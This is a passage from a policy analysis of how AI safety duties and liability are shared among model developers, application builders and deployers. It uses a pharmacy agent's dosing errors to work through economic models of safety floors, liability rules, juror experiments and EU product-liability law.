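This works best for information that the builder already has. Many firms could make a pharmacy agent, and one that offered full logs and a review setting might win business by doing so. The builder has less leverage over the developer. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A builder with five employees can threaten to leave one of those suppliers, but it has few alternatives and the supplier would hardly notice the loss. Even if the pharmacy switched builders, the new product could be subject to the same developer's terms.

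Size also determines who can use a contract well. A bank has lawyers, security staff and a regulator that already expects it to supervise its suppliers. The Act treats a bank's monitoring duty as fulfilled if the bank complies with the governance rules in financial services law. Small firms often lack the legal expertise to interpret the Act, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), which examined online tools meant to provide it. A small firm could therefore be much less likely than a bank to perform the same duty.

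Schnurr points out that a supplier with many customers could receive so many broad or speculative requests that useful ones might take longer to answer. He suggests that suppliers publish general information for everyone, share sensitive details confidentially, and let a trusted third party verify what they will not show customers. Publication would help small deployers most, because they would not have to negotiate for the information.

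The AI Office may also publish free model terms for contracts between builders and their suppliers. A small builder could use them to see what to ask for, but they are voluntary, so a supplier can decline them. A pharmacists' association could do more by negotiating one contract for several thousand shops. Lawmakers could go further and require builders to pass a developer's warnings on to every deployer, so that the warnings would no longer be subject to negotiation.

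Until something like this happens, a single pharmacy that cannot get the information can have the agent refer every dose question to a pharmacist. This requires little knowledge of the model and no concession from its developer, but the pharmacy loses part of the saving it bought the agent for.

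## What companies do when safety rules fall on one party or on several

A pharmacy that sends every dose question to a pharmacist must pay for the pharmacist's time. The application builder might have prevented the same dosing mistakes more cheaply by connecting the agent to past orders, but it has little reason to do so if only the pharmacy has a duty to prevent them. Economists have long studied this kind of problem, using examples such as drivers and pedestrians.

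### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that, apart from doing justice, accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them, insuring against them and running the legal system (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). By that standard, a safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents is a mistake. Manta, in *Best Cost Avoider*, also credits him with the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost and should therefore carry the burden.

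Sometimes two parties can each reduce the risk. Suppose doubled doses of paracetamol would cause £100,000 of harm a year if neither party acted. The builder can spend £10,000 a year to connect the agent to past orders, which prevents 60 percent of the harm. The pharmacy can spend £15,000 to have a pharmacist check the answers, which prevents half of whatever harm remains.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Remaining harm | Total |
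|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Past orders only | £10,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 |
| Pharmacist only | £15,000 | £50,000 | £65,000 |
| Both | £25,000 | £20,000 | £45,000 |

Using both safeguards is cheapest, but by a small margin. The pharmacist prevents £50,000 of harm when working alone, but only a further £20,000 once the agent can see past orders. If the pharmacist's checks cost £25,000, the builder should act alone. The pharmacist would also be worth less if he tended to miss the same cases as the software.

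Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general form. If one party spends x on care and the other spends y, p(x, y) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm, the aim is to minimise:

x + y + p(x, y)h

Shavell's two parties are an injurer and a victim. If the injurer always pays in full, the victim has no financial reason to be careful. One solution is to make the injurer pay only when the victim took reasonable care. Another is to make the injurer pay only for carelessness, so that the victims of careful injurers bear their own losses and have a reason to be careful too. Under either rule, both parties take the right amount of care, provided the courts set the required level correctly.

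That proviso is hard to meet because, to set the right level of care, a court generally has to know how each party's effort changes the chance of an accident, and builders and deployers often lack that information themselves. Shavell also notes that liability works poorly against a company that cannot pay. A builder with £50,000 in assets can lose only £50,000, even if its agent causes £5 million of harm. He lists several remedies, including safety regulation and making a party with some control over such a company pay instead.

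A company can also be careful and still do too much of something dangerous. Schäfer and Schönenberger give the example of an activity worth 100 to the company, with precautions that cost 80 and accidents that still cost other people 30. If the company has to pay only for accidents caused by its carelessness, it takes the precautions and keeps 20, although society loses 10. A careful pharmacy might likewise let its agent answer far more dose questions than it should. Making the company pay for every accident would correct this but would give victims less reason to be careful. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi, in *The Economics of Tort Law*, conclude that liability cannot give every party perfect incentives, so lawmakers have to choose among imperfect rules.

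### A safety rule that makes a product less safe

A regulator can instead require a minimum level of safety before anyone is hurt. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model to show that such a rule can reduce safety if it applies only to downstream companies.

The model has two companies, a developer and a "domain specialist" that adapts the developer's model for a particular use, which makes it an application builder. The developer goes first and raises safety from zero to b0. The builder then raises it to b1. The product brings in revenue of r × b1, so safer products earn more. The developer receives a share d of the revenue and the builder receives the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

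Developer's earnings = d·r·b1 − c0·b0²

Builder's earnings = (1 − d)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

The constants c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each company. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety (a floor) for either company or both. A company that would lose money can withdraw, and then neither earns anything.

In the simplest case, r, c0 and c1 are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Each extra unit of safety brings the builder 0.5 in revenue. The cost per unit of adding a little more is twice the amount already added, so the builder stops after adding 0.25. The developer faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

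Now the regulator requires the builder, but not the developer, to ensure that the product's safety is at least 0.40. The product is already at 0.50, but the rule changes what happens if the developer stops investing. Without the rule, the builder would still add only 0.25, so the developer would lose 0.125 in revenue to save 0.0625 in costs. With the rule, the builder would have to reach 0.40 alone, so the developer would lose only 0.05 in revenue and still save 0.0625. The developer therefore stops investing and earns 0.20. The builder pays 0.16 to reach the floor and keeps 0.04, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

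With these numbers, any safety floor between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the developer backfires. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep investing. At 0.50 or above, the rule requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided without it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in their model, for any fixed revenue split that gives both companies a share, there is a floor below the unregulated level that reduces safety when it applies to the builder alone. They also simulated 49,686 versions of the game in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that the floor backfired when it was just below the unregulated level.

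The size of the effect depends heavily on whether the companies can change the split. In the paper, they agree on it after the regulator announces the rule. If they choose the split that earns them the most in total, a floor of 0.40 does no harm. They can give the developer slightly less than 40 percent, so that it prefers to keep investing and safety stays at 0.50. Laufer and colleagues show that a floor of 0.49 still backfires under this kind of bargaining. The developer ends up with about 88 percent of the revenue and the builder earns nothing, but safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. The larger losses in safety occur only when the split is hard to renegotiate, as it probably would be for a small builder that pays a developer's list price.

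### Why both companies might want a rule

Other floors give very different results. With the same constants and an equal split, the formulas give:

| Floor | Developer raises safety to | Final safety | Developer earns | Builder earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 for the builder | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 for the builder | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
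| 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the builder | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both companies do better under the last row than with no rule, but a promise between them to follow it would not hold, because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds and receives only half of the extra revenue. Suppose they promise each other to add 0.50 each. Once the developer has added its 0.50, the builder earns 0.25 by keeping its promise and 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. If the builder breaks its promise this way, the developer is left with 0.125, less than it would earn without any deal. The developer expects this, so it does not invest.

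A floor of 1.0 on the builder makes the promise credible. But if the regulator sets no floor for the developer, the developer invests only 0.29, just enough to stop the builder from walking away, and the builder earns nothing. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe the joint floors as a commitment device. They prove that, for any fixed split in which both companies receive something, small enough increases in both floors above the unregulated levels leave both companies better off. They suggest this may help explain why some companies call for regulation. A contract could serve the same purpose if the companies could agree on a measure of safety and a court could check it.

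A floor of 1.0 on the builder alone produces exactly as much safety as the joint floors, so in this example the second floor protects the builder's income without making the public safer. With a floor on the developer alone, each increase above 0.25 also makes the final product safer, until the floor reaches about 0.68 and the developer would rather abandon the project. The model therefore gives no reason to fear that a developer-first law would backfire. It is mainly a warning against weak rules that apply only downstream.

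Joint floors do have an advantage for enforcement, because builders gain less by cheating. Laufer and colleagues assume that companies always comply, but a builder under a floor of 1.0 with no help from the law earns nothing by complying and could earn about 0.21 by secretly stopping at 0.54. Under the joint floors, cheating would raise its earnings only from 0.25 to 0.3125. A regulator that cannot inspect every builder should prefer the rule that makes cheating less profitable.

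### What the model leaves out

In the model, safety is a single number, and a unit of it counts the same whichever company adds it, so a builder can make up for anything the developer leaves out. In practice, a builder can connect an agent to past orders but cannot remove hazardous biology from an AI model's training data. If the developer skips a safeguard that the builder cannot add, the builder may be unable to meet a minimum safety requirement, however much it spends.

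It also leaves out harm to people who are not customers. The companies invest in safety because it brings in revenue. That assumption makes sense for a product that gives wrong doses, but much less for one that helps a stranger attack a hospital. Suppose each unit of safety also spared outsiders harm worth 1. The best level of safety for society would then be 2.0, where the companies' costs would use up all their revenue. Both companies would prefer a rule requiring equal contributions to no rule, but only up to a safety level of 1.5. Companies may therefore sincerely support a safety law but oppose one strict enough to protect outsiders.

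Another difficulty is that the rule in the analysis covers the developer's entire market. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three builders, in which a safety floor on all three makes two of their products less safe, and adding a floor for the developer removes the problem. But a real rule for pharmacies would cover only a small share of a large developer's customers, so the developer would be unlikely to cut back on safety for everyone because pharmacies had to make up the difference. A rule seems more likely to backfire where a developer does separate safety work for one regulated industry, or where the rule covers most of the products built on the developer's model.

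### When the cost moves into the price

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a different model and finds no backfiring. It considers one developer that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety. The firms then negotiate the fees they pay it, decide how much safety training to add and compete for customers. The firms bear the losses from accidents, through fines or damage to their reputations.

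Each firm in this model has its own safety target and makes up whatever the developer does not provide. If the target is 100 and the developer provides 30, the firm adds 70. A legal floor of 80 changes nothing, because the firm would reach 100 anyway. A floor of 120 raises safety, and the developer does not respond by investing less. A floor on the developer's contribution cannot lower total safety either. However, very strict rules could make the technology unprofitable, so that firms stop using it or the developer leaves the market.

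| Assumption | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Why safety pays | Safer products earn more revenue | Firms using the model have fewer accidents to pay for |
| Response when the developer does less | The builder adds the same amount, so safety falls | Firms make up the difference until they reach their target |
| When the companies agree on payment | Before the developer invests | After the developer invests |
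| Competition downstream | Not modelled | Two or more firms compete |

The second row explains most of the disagreement. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a developer that cuts back on safety normally ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A weak floor removes that penalty by forcing the builder to make up part of the difference. Tsoy's firms already do this without being forced, so a weak floor gives the developer nothing new to exploit. This seems to describe a bank with its own data and engineers reasonably well. A builder with five employees may not notice that a new version of the model is less safe, so it probably behaves more as Laufer and colleagues assume.

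Tsoy also examines laws that make the developer pay for accidents. If the law merely moves part of an existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and investment in safety and every company's profits stay the same. For example, suppose accidents cost a firm £10 per thousand conversations and the law shifts £4 of that to the developer. The developer raises its fee by £4, so the firm still pays £10 in total.

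This pass-through result applies only under narrow conditions, so the choice between developers and deployers may still matter. For this part of the analysis, Tsoy assumes that each firm and the developer negotiate the fee and the firm's safety work together. The developer can then insist that the firm keep up its safeguards even though the firm no longer pays for all of its accidents. In a real contract, the developer would have to specify those safeguards and check them. If it could not, a firm that had shifted part of its liability to the developer might become less careful.

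The result also requires the total liability to stay the same. Tsoy finds that additional liability can raise or lower investment. It gives companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces what they gain from investing. The first effect is stronger when safety work can prevent most of the accidents. Shavell's point about companies that can't pay matters here, because moving liability from a nearly bankrupt builder to a wealthy developer adds to the total. The developer will pay for harm that would otherwise have gone uncompensated.

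Fees can spread the cost of accidents between companies, but they can't transfer safety work from one company to another. If the law requires a developer to test its model for dangerous medical answers, adjusting prices doesn't make the pharmacy do that testing instead. Tsoy's result is therefore a reason to worry less about who pays first, but it has little bearing on which company should have to do which safety work. It also excludes catastrophic risks, which few companies could pay for anyway.

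Medical implants offer a real-world comparison. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied a sharp rise in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers to implant makers. They found that innovation fell substantially among the implant makers, but they found no significant effect on the suppliers' own polymer patents. In 1998 Congress passed a law to shield suppliers of implant materials from liability lawsuits (Campillo and Costello, 2000).

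This supports the idea that liability placed on a supplier affects the companies it supplies. But Tsoy's simple transfer of liability leaves everyone's profits unchanged, and the implant makers were clearly worse off, so the episode looks more like new liability. Galasso and Luo measured innovation, so their result does not show whether the implants that reached patients were safer.

### Safeguards that help competitors

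Even when a company pays for all the accidents it causes, it may neglect safeguards that mostly protect others. Suppose 50 builders use the same model, and a shared system for reporting dangerous answers would cost £100,000 a year and save each builder £10,000, or £500,000 in total. No builder would pay for the system alone, and each would prefer that the other 49 pay for it.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this problem leads companies to underinvest in society's ability to cope when prevention fails. Preparation benefits many organisations, but the burden falls on those that slow development, limit a product's uses or keep people and equipment on standby. Mengesha adds that companies may avoid committing to a specific response because vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors. For example, a company that has publicly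 promised to withdraw a model under certain conditions has less freedom when those conditions arise.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players could jointly pay to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much damage would trigger it, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI companies are in a similar position if they disagree about which abilities are dangerous and do not know how their competitors would handle those abilities.

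Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for specified emergencies. A regulator could look for gaps between the plans and run exercises to test them. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Two companies can both meet their individual safety floors and still have no plan for warning each other, and the proposal would help with that problem. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out.

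Mengesha's argument does not include measurements of how much companies spend, and it is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. A developer that sells access to its model can recover part of the cost of a safer model from every customer, and in Tsoy's analysis its investment grows with the number of firms it serves. It may still invest too little, because it negotiates with each firm after spending the money and recovers only part of the benefit. The firms might collectively gain by paying for more investment, but nobody negotiates for all of them. Underinvestment is likely to be worse for warnings about new kinds of attack, because a company that warns its competitors usually can't charge them. Subsidies or a legal duty to share warnings would address that problem more directly than a higher minimum safety standard for each product.

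### Testing the predictions

The two models lead to different predictions, which researchers could test as new laws take effect. The EU's current rules fall mainly on developers, but its postponed rules for high-risk systems will also bind the builders of those systems. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, adding a floor of 1.0 for the builder to a floor of 0.5 for the developer raises safety from 0.75 to 1.0, doubles the developer's earnings and cuts the builder's by a fifth. If real companies resemble that example, products should become safer, and developers should welcome the new rules more than builders do.

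Researchers could most easily detect backfiring where a government regulates only builders or deployers and sets a standard slightly below what most products already achieve. They could check whether developers reduce their safety work for that industry, for instance by dropping a specialised test or telling customers to add their own filter. If safety fell under a weak rule but not under a strict one, that would be strong evidence for the model. If builders made up for whatever developers stopped doing, Tsoy's account would look more plausible.

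To test pass-through, researchers would need a legal change that moved an existing liability to developers without increasing total liability. They could compare fees, contract terms and accident rates before and after the change. Higher fees with unchanged accident rates would fit Tsoy's prediction. Developers also change their prices and models for other reasons, so researchers would need a comparison group, such as customers of the same model in a country where the law didn't change.

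Studies of older products suggest that this kind of research is possible. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo studied the effects of lawsuits using changes in public information about medical device failures and in whether federal law overrode state law. They found that litigation appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. They also concluded that safety regulation and liability affect each other, so a study of only one could credit it with the other's effects.

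For AI, the hardest part may be measuring safety consistently across products and over time. Companies' own accident reports could rise after a new law only because the law required more reporting. An independent tester could avoid this problem by asking 100 pharmacy agents the same set of questions every few months, including some from a customer who has already bought a cold remedy. The tester would have to keep the questions secret and replace some of them each round, or builders could prepare their agents for the test without making them safer for real customers.

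## Who answers for a harm when several parties had a duty

A safety rule gives a company little reason to spend money if the company expects someone else to pay for the harm. Suppose the pharmacy's customer takes too much paracetamol, damages her liver and sues. The pharmacy says it bought a finished product. The application builder says the model wrote the answer, and the developer says it never knew a pharmacy was using its model. All three statements are true, and critics of shared responsibility fear that a court will accept them all and hold nobody responsible.

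### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to show that any one of them was responsible for it. Lawyers and philosophers call this the problem of many hands. A policy brief from interface, a European think tank, applies the term to AI agents, because several companies develop, integrate and deploy them. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent with several add-on skills. Each skill passes its own safety review, but together they break a regulation in a way that no single review could have detected.

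How serious the problem is depends on how lawmakers assign the duty. They can divide it, for instance by requiring the builder to connect the agent to past orders and the pharmacy to have a pharmacist check the answers. This can leave gaps, such as a cold remedy from a supermarket, which neither task covers. Lawmakers can instead duplicate the duty by requiring both companies to take reasonable steps against doubled doses. This covers the gap, but each company may relax because the other is also checking.

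A second check can lose its benefit if each company relaxes because it knows about the other. Suppose a company catches 90 percent of dangerous answers when it believes it is the only check, but 60 percent when it knows of another. Two such companies, if their checks fail independently, would together miss 16 percent of dangerous answers, while one company that believed it was alone would miss 10 percent. In this example, the second check helps only if each company still catches more than about 68 percent.

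The objection is a good one against a law that only tells everyone to be careful. But lawmakers can instead give each company a specific task and let a customer claim her whole loss from any company that neglected its task. That company then can't escape liability by proving that another was careless too.

### One claim under three rules

Suppose a court values the customer's loss at £100,000 and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the builder, 30 percent to the pharmacy, 10 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the customer, who didn't read the label on her cold remedy. The builder is bankrupt and uninsured. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules that American courts use in such cases.

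Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own share. The customer collects £30,000 from the pharmacy and £10,000 from the developer, but cannot recover the builder's £50,000.

Under joint and several liability, she can make any one of the companies pay the full £90,000 they owe her. She would probably choose the developer, which has the most money. The developer could then ask the pharmacy to contribute. American courts usually spread a bankrupt party's share in proportion to fault, so the developer would end up paying £22,500 and the pharmacy £67,500. In a 1983 case, a California court also made a claimant who was partly at fault absorb some of the shortfall. If a court did that here, the customer would lose £10,000 of the builder's £50,000.

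Under contributory negligence, any fault of her own bars the claim.

| Rule | Customer recovers if every company can pay | Customer recovers if the builder cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its share | £90,000 | £40,000 |
| Any company can have to pay the whole | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| The same, but the customer absorbs part of the shortfall | £90,000 | £80,000 |
| Any fault of her own bars the claim | £0 | £0 |

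A milder version of contributory negligence bars the claim only when the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50 percent. The customer's share here is well below that. But if a jury put it at 49 percent, she could recover up to £51,000, and at 50 percent she would get nothing.

Some states set a threshold for defendants too, so that only a company with at least 51 percent of the fault can be made to pay the other companies' shares. This would not help the customer, because no company reached 51 percent and the one that came closest is bankrupt.

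Joint and several liability most directly addresses the fear that nobody will pay, but it can be harsh. If the pharmacy also went bankrupt, the developer could have to pay £90,000 despite bearing only 10 percent of the fault. It would pay nothing if the court found it free of fault, so developers would have a strong reason to contest even a finding of slight carelessness.

### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

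A court can't order an AI system to pay, but jurors may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues tested who receives that blame when jurors have to assign it to someone else. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI system's deployer, its user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault among the other three. In the last round, participants learned two rules about who pays, and a calculator showed them how their percentages translated into money.

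Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once, in a total of 97 verdicts. In 71 of these verdicts (73 percent), some of the AI's share went to people other than the deployer in the second round: to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17.

Whether this is unfair depends on where the AI's share should go. In the manuscript case, three participants started with the same percentages but redistributed them differently.

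| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three participants | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the deployer the AI's whole share, much as the law holds an employer liable for an employee's acts. Participant B kept the other three shares in their original proportions. Participant C reduced the deployer's share even though there was more blame to distribute. The 73 percent figure includes verdicts like B's. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only verdicts that departed from the original proportions as C's did, the figure fell to 27 percent (26 of 95 verdicts).

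The lower figure is better evidence of a problem, because B made no new judgement about who was careless. Those 26 verdicts are about 7 percent of all verdicts in the analysis. Some participants may simply have changed their minds, and the experiment can't rule this out because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. Each participant decided alone after reading a short description, without hearing witnesses, so the experiment cannot show how often real juries would do the same.

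In the last round, the researchers looked for participants who adjusted their findings to get a payment they preferred, and found few. Participants crossed the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 verdicts after learning about it, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned about it. One participant raised the deployer's share of fault from 10 percent to exactly 51 percent, the point at which the deployer could owe the full compensation.

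Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and cause a single harm that a court cannot divide. Under this rule, a careless deployer would still have to pay even if jurors shifted the AI's blame to a user with no money. Their results offer some evidence that jurors would rarely find an innocent company at fault just to get a victim paid.

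The proposal would help the pharmacy's customer less. In the experiment, the user and the victim were different people, but she is both. If jurors moved the AI's blame to her, a court would deduct that share from her claim before deciding which company paid the rest. The experiment also treated developer and deployer as one party, because Nguyen and colleagues expect companies to settle their shares by contract. That is realistic for Microsoft and OpenAI, but much less realistic for a small pharmacy that has to accept its suppliers' standard terms.

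### Product liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive adopts joint and several liability and removes the need to prove carelessness. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use (Council of the EU, 2024). Builders can easily foresee that a customer will ask about one medicine without mentioning another.

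Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, according to a European Parliament summary. Germany's new rules will take effect that day, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria will probably be late, because its government had not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after the deadline. If the builder launched its agent in October 2026, a claim would normally fall under the 1985 directive.

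When a defective component makes a finished product defective, the injured person can claim from the makers of both. A language model probably counts as a component, since the definition includes intangible items and digital services built into a product. A company that puts its name on a product and presents itself as the maker counts as a manufacturer, even if another firm designed it, so the pharmacy's position may depend on whether the product carries its logo. The company that pays the injured person can then seek contributions from the others. In Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024), Alexander Kennedy of the law firm Clifford Chance said the aim was to ensure that an injured person can always hold some EU business liable.

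Under the Directive, manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from a software update under their control. If the developer's overnight update made the agent's answers worse, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the model was sound the day before.

Joint liability still applies only to companies that are each liable in their own right. In the paracetamol case, a court might find that the agent was defective because it had no access to past orders, but that the model was sound because it quoted the packet correctly. The customer could not then claim from the developer under the Directive. With the builder bankrupt, her claim might depend on whether its logo made the pharmacy a manufacturer. A court could also reduce or reject her claim if her own negligence contributed to the injury.

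The Directive covers injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand must pay for injuries under these rules, but not for money the agent loses. An applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring system would have to rely on other laws. A company hacked by another firm's agents would too, because only individuals can claim under the Directive.

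Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside commercial activity. The maker of a freely shared model may also be hard to hold liable under general negligence law. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a framework from three Harvard researchers in which responsibility for such a model is diffuse once thousands of developers have copied and changed it. A creator could still be liable for sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness.

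### The directive the EU dropped

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) explains that the directive would have let people demand evidence from the provider of a high-risk system that they suspected of harming them. Courts would also have presumed a link between the provider's fault and the system's harmful output. Both measures would have helped claimants who knew that several companies were involved but did not know what any of them had done.

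The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in an October 2026 debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the rules to cover testing and development as well as products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

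Kokalari's reply doesn't consider the injured person. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in an interview for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them. Those fines don't pay an injured customer's medical bills. The revised Product Liability Directive will let customers recover some of those costs, so the case for another law is strongest for losses the directive doesn't cover, including those from experiments that go wrong before a product exists.

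### Lawsuits so far

Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that blame the machine or its users. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the arguments that users can check the answers themselves and that they know not to trust AI blindly, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Two years earlier, Air Canada lost a case in which it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own promises. Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026).

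Companies can still blame one another. The German court did not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer, because Google both makes and runs its summaries.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, doesn't raise that question either. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). A judgment could help define how carefully a developer has to test its models. That would be useful to later claimants, who will probably have to prove carelessness. The law professor Ryan Calo expects American courts to avoid imposing strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could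 rein in runaway AI* (2026).

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* comes closer to the pharmacy's situation. The case concerns a teenager's suicide and his conversations with a chatbot that Character Technologies ran. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that Google remained a defendant, although it did not deploy the chatbot, because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. So a company upstream can face a claim alongside the deployer, but the ruling only let the claim proceed and did not set either company's share of the responsibility. Google's alleged knowledge also matters because a developer that sells online access to thousands of builders could more plausibly argue that it knew nothing about a particular product.

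Claimants do not always sue both companies. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in 2023, the claimant sued Microsoft over its Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court allowed a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employer's agent. That theory applies to an application builder, but Hilbert finds it unclear whether it would also apply to the company that trained the underlying model.

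Nguyen and colleagues report that a 2026 Colorado law explicitly allocates fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The rule applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems influenced, and courts must still determine each party's share.

### Three ways to divide the blame

In 2023, Kretschmer and colleagues proposed settling part of this question in advance by sorting cases according to whether the system keeps changing after release and what goes wrong with its data.

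| Source of the problem | System stays fixed after release | System keeps changing after release |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as new facts or privacy rules | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| People's behaviour, such as attempts to manipulate the system | Deployer liable | Developer and deployer jointly liable |

They illustrate the scheme with a car park that uses software to read number plates. If the country introduces a new plate design, the developer should update the software. If a driver uses a fake plate, the car park's operator should bear the loss. A chatbot that learns from its users is different, because both the developer and the deployer can reduce the risk that someone feeds it biased material. Under the scheme, the developer could not use a contract to pass its part of the joint duty to the deployer, which often lacks the technical ability to correct the model.

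The scheme would give companies more certainty than a vague duty to cooperate, but it fits the paracetamol case poorly. The builder and pharmacy made a mistake in setting up the agent. Nobody manipulated it, and no medical fact had changed. The scheme also has no separate category for the builder.

Hilbert would divide liability according to the human choices behind an AI system's output. He identifies five layers: the goal that a developer sets, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions and the oversight afterwards. At each layer, a court would ask who made the choice, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the blame it deserves. More specific choices would carry more responsibility, so the builder's instruction to avoid follow-up questions would count for more than the developer's general decision to let its model discuss medicines.

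That seems a sensible way to rank the parties, but it does not produce percentages. Two juries could agree that the builder was most at fault, yet one could assign it 40 percent of the responsibility and the other 80 percent. Hilbert acknowledges that shares are hard to prove when many companies build one system. He suggests borrowing from American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor owes a share and must prove any claim that it should owe less. This would spare the customer investigating three companies. It would also favour companies that keep good records, since a builder with no logs would struggle to prove that it should owe less.

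Hu and colleagues want to create those records while an agent works. They would use them to estimate how much each party's decisions contributed to the harm:

contribution = chance of harm as events happened − chance of harm without that party's decision

Suppose the chance of a dangerous overdose was 20 percent with the agent as it was.

| Different decision | Chance of harm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
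| The builder connects the agent to past orders | 4% | 16 points |
| The pharmacy has a pharmacist check the answer | 8% | 12 points |
| The developer trains the model to ask about other medicines | 16% | 4 points |

The contributions add up to 32 points, more than the original 20, because the safeguards overlap. Hu and colleagues make a party's responsibility proportional to its contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A company can't avoid responsibility by staying ignorant, because the test is what a well-informed company in its position should have expected. If all three should have foreseen the harm and together bear all the responsibility, the builder's share is 50 percent, the pharmacy's 37.5 percent and the developer's 12.5 percent.

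The formula gives the wrong result when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the developer never trained the model to ask follow-up questions and the builder also told it not to ask any. Correcting only one of these failures would not have prevented the harm, so the formula sets each company's contribution at zero. Hu and colleagues assign any remaining blame to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards or certification. Here, that would leave both careless companies with no blame. Courts would instead need to ask whether the two failures together caused the harm.

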